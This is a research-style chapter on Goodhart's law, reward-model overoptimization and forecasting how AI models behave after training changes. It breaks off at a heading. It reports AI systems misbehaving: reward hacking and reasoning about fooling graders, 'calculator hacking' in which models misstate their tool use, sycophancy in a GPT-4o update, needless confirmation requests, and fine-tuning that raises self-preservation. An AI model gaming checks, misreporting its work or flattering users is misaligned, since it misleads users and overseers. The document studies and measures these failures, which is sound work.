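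Adversarial training improved KataGo's play on the rings it had practiced on and some similar ones, but it did not repair the network's judgment, since a slightly larger ring was still harder for it. Language models may do better because they often know the relevant concept already. A Go network has to discover what makes a ring safe, whereas a language model has read a great deal about permission and honesty, so training may only need to connect its behavior to what it knows. The transfer in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* is consistent with this, as is the success of Anthropic's advice data in reducing misbehavior by agents.

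To find out whether a repair works, developers would have to test the repaired model against attackers trained after the repair, with a realistic budget. Withstanding the old attacks is much weaker evidence. Developers can also make failures harder to find. The Go adversaries trained against frozen copies that they could query without limit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit attempts, withhold numerical scores and update the model during an attack, but it loses those options for any version whose weights it has published.

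## Strong optimization of a measured quantity

An adversary searches for inputs on which a proxy fails. People who only want good results can trigger the same failures by searching hard for outputs that score well.

Suppose the support company has its assistant write 1,000 replies to each complaint. A second model predicts how satisfied the customer will be with each reply, and the company sends the reply with the highest predicted satisfaction. The customers, the subject and the tools are the same as when the assistant wrote a single reply. Suppose also that each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of promising a refund that the policy does not allow, and that the second model always rates such a promise highest. The share of customers who receive a false promise then rises from 0.1 percent when the company sends the first reply to 63 percent when it sends the highest-rated of 1,000.

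This is an example of *Goodhart's law* (named after the economist Charles Goodhart), the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### A designer's metric and a model's proxy

The satisfaction prediction is a *metric* that the company chose and can read and replace, but developers usually cannot read a proxy goal that the assistant has learned. Picking the best of 1,000 replies does not change the assistant's weights or goals, so the false promises are not a case of goal misgeneralization. If the company instead trained the assistant to raise the prediction, the problem would be the goal the company specified.

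Most mathematical and experimental work on Goodhart's law is about metrics. The results also apply to a learned proxy if the model compares many options and picks the one that best serves the proxy. An agent that plans how to make customers sound satisfied does this, but a model that habitually chooses option A does not.

The extra search must also leave the measure's errors uncorrected. KataGo's learned ratings were wrong about rings, but searching further often helped it because the search could reach the capture and correct the rating. But comparing a finished reply with more alternatives doesn't correct the reply's score.

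### Normal errors

In the simplest case, the measured score P of a draft is its true value U plus an error E. Suppose U and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A draft with P = 4 might be excellent and accurately scored (U = 4, E = 0), or average and scored much too high (U = 0, E = 4).

The probability density of any pair is proportional to exp(−(U² + E²)/2). Substituting E = 4 − U gives

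U² + (4 − U)² = 2(U − 2)² + 8

This is smallest at U = 2 and symmetric around it, so the expected true value is 2, half the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. With both means at zero, it is

E[U | P = p] = p × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(E))

If the error had three times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 would correspond to an expected true value of only 1.

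The table applies the equal-variance case to picking the highest-scoring of n drafts.

| Drafts | Expected top score | Expected true value of that draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

This is the *regressional* form of Goodhart's law. Selection favors errors that inflate the score as well as real quality, so the selected option is, on average, worse than its score suggests. But its expected true value still rises with more search, and a developer who knows the variances of quality and error can discount the score accordingly.

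### Heavy-tailed errors

More search stops helping if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, that probability might be 1/x³ for any x above 1.

Suppose a draft scores 20. If U and E are both normal, an even split (U = 10, E = 10) has a density proportional to exp(−100), while an ordinary draft with a huge error (U = 0, E = 20) has one proportional to exp(−200), so the even split is far more likely. With the heavy-tailed error, an error above 20 is one-eighth as likely as one above 10, but a true value above 10 still has a probability below 1 in 10²³. Nearly every draft that scores 20 is then an ordinary draft with a huge error.

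*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the true value U and the error E are independent and E has a sufficiently heavier tail than U, the expected true value under extreme selection falls to the average of unselected drafts. Milder selection can still help. The paper also proves that if E's tail is light enough and U has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as selection strengthens.

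Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in two *reward models*, networks that learn from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. The scores looked roughly normally distributed on text written by a chatbot, and the results for random text were ambiguous. This suggests light-tailed errors, although a more powerful search might find extreme scores that theirs missed.

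Even light-tailed errors can cause trouble if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for answers whose true value is below −1 or above 1, but has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for answers in between. The score is correct on average at every true value. But an answer that scores 10 almost certainly has a true value between −1 and 1, because an error of 10 or more has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million and a true value of 10 is far rarer. Even with a very extensive search, the highest-scoring answer ends up with a true value no higher than about 1.

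In the *extremal* form of Goodhart's law, the relation between the measure and the true value changes once selection moves beyond the usual range. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on data in which longer answers do better. It continues to reward length after extra length has stopped improving the answer.

### Overoptimization curves

To study *overoptimization*, researchers need to measure how hard they are optimizing. They often use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the optimized model π and the starting model π₀:

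D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_x π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

The sum runs over all possible outputs x, and π(x) is the probability that the optimized model produces x. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. If the starting model gives each of two answers half the time and the optimized model gives one of them 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. For *best-of-n selection*, which takes the highest-scoring of n drafts, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 drafts.

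Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

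- Best-of-n selection: d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy reward model and the method. The researchers chose the first curve using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 drafts. The gain there is 1.25, and it falls to 1.16 at 60,000 drafts. The whole gain would be lost only at about 200 billion drafts, so a developer who overshoots the peak somewhat loses little of the gain in this example. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

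The curves show averages over many questions. For the question of what is full of holes but still holds water, the proxy scored a sponge highest among 10 answers, and the gold model also gave it a high score. Among 1,000 answers, the proxy scored a tornado highest, but the gold model scored it well below average. Among 30,000, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the pothole got a higher gold score than the sponge.

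Only the amount of optimization changed, so the increase clearly caused the average decline. The reward model's errors were there from the start, but mild selection rarely picked outputs affected by them.

Regressional Goodhart alone would make the gold score rise steadily with the proxy score, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline and b mainly to the extremal form. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b. A larger language model did not overoptimize sooner, but they compared only two sizes. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

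Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits *direct alignment* methods, even though these train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

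Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

The reasoning resembles that behind the table of drafts. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the expected maximum of N normal values grows only with the square root of log N. The comparisons therefore provide no further information to exploit beyond a divergence of about log M. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule for M fitted well, although a curve proportional to log M itself fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 percent.

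### Stopping early and choosing cautiously

The curves suggest stopping optimization at the peak, but the proxy score keeps rising there, so developers need another measure to find the peak. They can have people rate samples at intervals, but the ratings must capture what the proxy misses.

Many developers instead lower the reward as the model's KL divergence from its starting point grows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like early stopping. The penalized model stopped diverging sooner, but its gold score at any given divergence was no better. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

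A divergence penalty can fail completely if scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³, and a model learns to produce outputs scoring above 10,000 in 0.1 percent of cases but otherwise barely changes. Its average score rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.02. If scores were normally distributed with variance 1, that divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence, yet be no more useful than the starting model. Capping the score would prevent this, but a cap can do harm where extreme values are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

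Conservative selection penalizes uncertainty about the score. For example, developers can score each draft with five reward models and use the lowest score. A draft with scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 then loses to one that gets 6 from all five. Aouad and colleagues note that pessimistic scoring and combining several reward models can reduce overoptimization. But if all five models overrate flattery, even the lowest score will be too high for a flattering draft.

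Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimized model's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k equal stages this way produces an extra gain of b d log k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round of retraining helps less. Retraining does not reduce the regressional part.

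### Features that the measure leaves out

A measure can also fail because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which several attributes compete for limited resources. A person values all of the attributes but gives a system a fixed objective that includes only some of them.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path, using invented starting values and assuming that the two attributes omitted from the objective cannot fall below zero.

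| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Measured value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Fully optimized | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement, but it then does harm by increasingly reducing diversity and well-being.

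Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large under three conditions. States of the world that are too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, at least one attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough, and the system must push its objective to the limit.

For any minimum acceptable true value, one of the possible states that meet it has the highest measured value. From that state, the system can take a little more from an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on a measured one, which raises the measured value. So the state with the highest measured value overall must have a true value below the acceptable minimum.

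This argument does not depend on who chose the objective. If the support assistant has learned a proxy that omits correct payments, and it optimizes that proxy fully, the theorem applies under the same conditions.

The theorem does not specify how soon the harm begins, and real systems may stop optimizing long before the limit. It also assumes a fixed objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they update the objective often enough and the system changes the world slowly enough without wasting resources. Designers could also hold the omitted attributes constant, but they may not know what they have omitted.

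An objective can also fail badly without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small reward for a useful intermediate step can be enough to cause this. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and must then travel 1,000 steps before it can try again, but it mistakenly earns 5 per step for waiting at a stop along the way. The best policy under that reward is to wait forever, because repeatedly reaching the goal earns an average of only about 0.1 per step. The agent that kept collecting useless keys may have learned a mild version of this error.

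### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an earlier statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

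The tests before release had a similar flaw. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But user approval was also part of the new reward, so this test could not show where approval and good advice diverge. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

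This looks like the omitted-features problem, but it does not fully fit the overoptimization curves, because they show the effect of increasing pressure on an unchanged measure and OpenAI changed the measure. The new rewards probably caused much of the shift, and training then strengthened whatever earned approval. Some of the sycophancy may have predated post-training, since researchers have also found it in a base model.

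OpenAI could separate these causes by training copies of the model with the old and new rewards for different lengths of time. If sycophancy grew with longer training under the old rewards, more optimization would have been enough to cause it, but if it grew only under the new rewards, the change of target was necessary. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic.

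### Cheating rates in 2026

In 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of *reward hacking*, or exploiting loopholes to score well without completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, reward hacking occurred in 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

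Rates also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11 percent, and the next-lowest was 39 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The UK AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

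TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that the habit of cheating often comes from training, where passing a check earns reward even if the model skipped the work. On this account, the test scenarios reveal a tendency that optimization in training caused.

The tracker cannot confirm this, because it compares finished models that differ in many ways. Its results do count against the idea that more optimization always means more cheating, since GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least and is one of the most capable models available. What developers reward seems to matter more than how much they train. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) likewise found cheating rates from 0 to 13.9 percent among 13 models, with sharp differences between styles of post-training. Running the same scenarios on one model at successive stages of training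 would provide stronger evidence. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI did see its agents attempt shortcuts more often as training went on.

A simple proxy does not explain all of this cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that agents sometimes reason explicitly about fooling the grader, which suggests fitness-seeking. It also cites Thaman's finding that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This is consistent with a model that has learned to "pass the check" and does not treat exploits as wrong.

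Gray Swan says developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats at 0.8 percent of opportunities, and each is independent of the others, it has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

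## Experiments in forecasting behavior after a shift

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed a model's situation and recorded what it did. Developers would rather know what a model will do before they release it. Three studies made forecasts and checked them against measured behavior. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) predicted which objects small maze agents would go for. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) predicted how strengthening one trait in a language model would change its other traits. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) predicted how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ordinary use.

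| Study | What it forecast | Information behind the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Young | Which of two objects an agent reaches first | The objects that earned reward in training |
| Hunter and colleagues | Changes in 23 traits after training for another one | Results from other models or methods, or an AI forecaster's judgment |
| Williams and colleagues | Rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior after release | The new model's replies in old conversations |

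The three studies score their forecasts differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. A more useful test is whether each forecast beat a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change.

### Preferences that training never asked for

Brown and Young trained small neural networks to move through 8-by-8 mazes to an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations of three colors and four shapes. They then put copies of these agents through a second stage of training on one of eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents. The core analysis covers these 108 agents. They later trained another 190, for a total of 298, and in some of that training the maze also contained a worthless second object.

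They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects and ran 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had a color or shape that had never been part of a training goal.

The core agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, the researchers gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

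P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If an agent prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, it should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. If it preferred C to A instead, no set of scores would fit its choices. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. These scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

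The agents therefore had coherent preferences between objects they had never had to compare in training. This doesn't show that they had goals in a deeper sense, because an agent that heads for whatever looks most like its training object would also have coherent preferences. The result is also not yet a forecast of behavior from training, because the scores came from the same agent's other choices.

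### Salient features and early goals

If an agent has earned reward only from red crosses, "reach red things" and "reach crosses" fit its training equally well. Shape usually influenced what the agents later pursued more than color did, and the cross shape had the most influence. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the least influence.

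In the 2022 maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent usually chose color over shape, so a developer could not rely on a general rule that agents favor shape over color.

Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage.

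An early goal could also prevent the agent from learning a later one. When both training objects were red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red, and it learned to value the new shape much less than an agent trained only on the second object did. This is probably because an agent that already heads for red things will reach a red cross anyway, so it gains little from learning about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. Reversing the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably if the objects shared a feature.

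### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young introduced *latent policy gradients*, a method that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of objects it trained on. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The simulation works as follows:

1. A list φ describes each object by ten features (four colors and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others.
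2. The object's value to the agent is v = φ · Sw. The table S, called the saliency matrix, controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
3. In a maze with objects a and b, the chance of reaching a first is exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. For each stage of training, gradient ascent adjusts w to increase p + τh(p). Here p is the chance of reaching the training object, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, which keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.

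The researchers fitted S, τ and the starting value of w once for all the agents, which took 57 numbers in total.

If the training maze has no second object, the gradient is proportional to 1 − τv, so training stops changing w when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was about 0.7, so the target value is about 1.4. If we assume for simplicity that all features are equally salient, do not affect each other and start at zero, each stage divides the value still missing equally between the object's two features.

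| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red crosses only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red. Its value has only 0.7 left to gain, so the cross shape gains 0.35, half of what it would have gained without the first stage. The diamond shape keeps its value of 0.7 because nothing in the second stage reduces it. In this example, the agent would choose a red diamond 53 percent of the time, a red cross 38 percent and neither 9 percent, even though its most recent training was on red crosses.

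Real features differ in salience. In the fitted model, training on red crosses raises the value of the cross shape about twice as much as it raises the value of red.

The hardest tests involved kinds of training that the researchers had left out when fitting the method. In one, they fitted it to agents with a single stage of training and predicted the preferences of agents with two. In the other, they fitted it to agents trained without a second object in the maze and predicted the preferences of agents trained with a second object. The table gives the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted choices, where zero means a perfect match.

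| Method | One stage to two stages | No second object to second object |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method reduced error relative to the random predictor by about half in the first test and by 58 percent in the second. Ignoring the first stage made the predictions clearly worse, so training history helps predict behavior. Ignoring only the order of the stages made little difference, which suggests the order effects matter for some agents but not for most.

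The method also identified the preferred object in 87.7 percent of pairs, or 79.0 percent when the researchers ignored how often the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used for fitting, so they are less impressive than they look. Overfitting seems slight, though, because the error barely rose when the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories.

These experiments all used toy agents. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one run per training history, and the preference for shape is typical of that type of network. Even the "new" kinds of training used the same mazes and features. The method also requires a complete list of features. For the agent that ran past its coin, that list would have had to include "the end of the level". Nobody has such a list for a language model.

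### How training for one trait changes others

Hunter and colleagues studied *propensities*, a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, as distinct from its abilities. They chose 24, including cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking and risk affinity, and tried to strengthen each one in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Another AI model then scored the models' answers for all 24 propensities from 0 to 100.

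They used up to four methods on each model:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward

*Spillover* is the change in another trait, B, after the researchers strengthened trait A. To measure it, they converted each score s to q = (s + 0.5)/101 and took log(q/(1 − q)), so a rise from 50 to 90 counts about as much as a rise from 90 to 99. They then averaged the results over the test questions and divided by the standard deviation to compare traits.

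Some spillover was unwelcome. Fine-tuning for cooperation made the models comply more with harmful requests (a rise of 0.84 in these units) and become more punitive (0.62). A developer who checked only for cooperation would have missed both effects. Fine-tuning models to claim sentience raised their tendency toward self-preservation by 1.10. On average, though, the effect on other traits was about a quarter as large as the effect on the targeted trait.

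The researchers judged each forecasting method by the *rank correlation* between its forecasts and the spillover they measured. They ranked the effects from the largest decrease to the largest increase, ranked the forecasts the same way, and compared the two orders. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The last column below assumes normal distributions and converts each correlation into the approximate chance that a forecast puts two randomly chosen effects in the right order, which would be 50 percent for guessing.

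| Forecast of spillover from fine-tuning | Rank correlation | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| System prompt for the same trait | 0.58 | 70% |
| Average effect of training for other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 | 62% |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 | 58% |

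A rank correlation doesn't measure whether a forecast gets the sizes of the effects right. A method that predicted every effect to be ten times too large could still score 1. The forecasts from human psychology did tend to overestimate the effects. They also had the wrong sign for cooperation, predicting that it would make models more caring and less willing to help with harm.

The best method requires training other models on the same data. It could still be useful if those models are small and take little compute to train. But two of the three models tested are versions of the same model, so the test provides less evidence about unrelated models than it might seem to.

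The third row of the table shows that much of the spillover had little to do with the trait being trained. The effects of fine-tuning for other traits predicted spillover as well as a system prompt for the trained trait did. Almost any fine-tuning moved Qwen3.5-9B back toward its base version, so that it refused fewer harmful requests and showed less concern for the user. This resembles Anthropic's explanation that Claude 4 fell back on pre-training where its post-training had a gap, although here fine-tuning seems to have undone earlier post-training.

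Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions and test questions but not the results. The researchers asked it to forecast using various theories, for example that fine-tuning teaches a surface style or that it shifts the model's persona. None of the theories led to clearly better forecasts than letting it follow its intuition. It made one set of forecasts for all three models, so it could not predict differences between them.

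Spillover also differed by training method, with a correlation of only 0.42 between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so a forecast based on fine-tuning may not help them much with the spillover that concerns them most. The best predictor of spillover from reinforcement learning was again spillover from the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.63.

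### Reading the training data before using it

An AI forecaster can do better than Claude did here if it has more information. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure, such as deception. Leading models that answered directly performed close to chance, ranking a case where the failure increased above one where it did not 48 to 65 percent of the time.

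Chen and colleagues then split the problem into parts. An AI auditor read the data, and a second step rated how consistently the data encouraged the failure and how broadly it encouraged misbehavior. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often the failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the AI model already showed it. This raised the figure to 80 percent on stronger models and datasets not used to fit the statistical model. But the failures were answers to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the ratings to remove bad examples from real training data, models improved on those questions but did not clearly improve in open conversations.

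People may be no better than AI models at forecasting these changes in behavior. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 training datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. Leading models predicted the changes better than people did, though the comparison puts people at a disadvantage because the search for datasets favored ones that would surprise human readers.

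These results apply to small, deliberate changes to a finished model. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the 50 example answers for one trait inevitably showed slight signs of others. Full post-training uses far more data and several methods. The tests used questions and answers, not agents with tools, so they don't show whether a model that became more power-seeking in conversation would take power-seeking actions.

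### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, comes much closer to real use. Williams and colleagues took people's conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind of misbehavior as their forecast. After release, the same graders checked the new model's real replies.

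The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers replayed the openings of some conversations and used others, including some 700,000 with GPT-5.4, to measure the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after release but before looking at the results.

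OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared these prompts with Deployment Simulation as ways to predict whether each of nine kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common with each of three releases. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

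The gap of 12 to 7 somewhat overstates the advantage. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were for extremist content, which none of the models produced in response to those prompts, so the prompts could not show a direction. More importantly, a developer does not know in advance which rates will change a lot. Judging by the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight of the 20 categories, and the direction was right in five of those eight.

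The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
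|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling in the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, but overall it did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual number of faults. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no statistical evidence that it was the better forecast (p = 0.66). It was closer to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less.

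A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat when most rates barely change, but it can never predict a new problem. When the simulation forecasts a large change, however, developers cannot yet be confident that the change is real.

### Calculator hacking

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues class it as a form of reward hacking. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The real rate rose instead to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

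The simulation was better at discovering the behavior than at measuring it. An automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found calculator hacking, which would have alerted OpenAI before the model's actual release. But calculator hacking was relatively common, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in this traffic, so this one success is weak evidence of how many rarer problems an audit would find.

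### Unrealistic surroundings and changed conversations

A forecast of this kind can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations with users. The model and the conversations are the same in that replay as in real use, so any difference between the replayed and real rates must, apart from chance, come from the simulated surroundings. Any difference between the replays of old and new conversations comes from the conversations.

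Suppose replaying old conversations gives a rate of 10, replaying new ones gives 20, and the real rate is 60. The changed conversations then account for a factor of 2 and the unrealistic surroundings for a factor of 3, so the forecast of 10 is 6 times too low. The two errors can also cancel out. If the real rate were 10, the forecast would match it even though each error was a factor of 2.

The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from unrealistic surroundings. With perfectly realistic surroundings, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Tools are one cause, because a web search today returns different results than it did last month. But the researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve real users, which they have since corrected.

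Coding agents are a harder test, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to coding agents. At first, an AI judge that compared a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the second model access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

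The result is promising, but the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path. Developers most need to know about these cases, where a new model tries something no earlier model tried.

The errors from changed conversations may look small because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were only months apart and had similar users. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that the forecasts got worse where current use differed most from the old data, especially for technical tasks and agents.

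### Whether the model can tell

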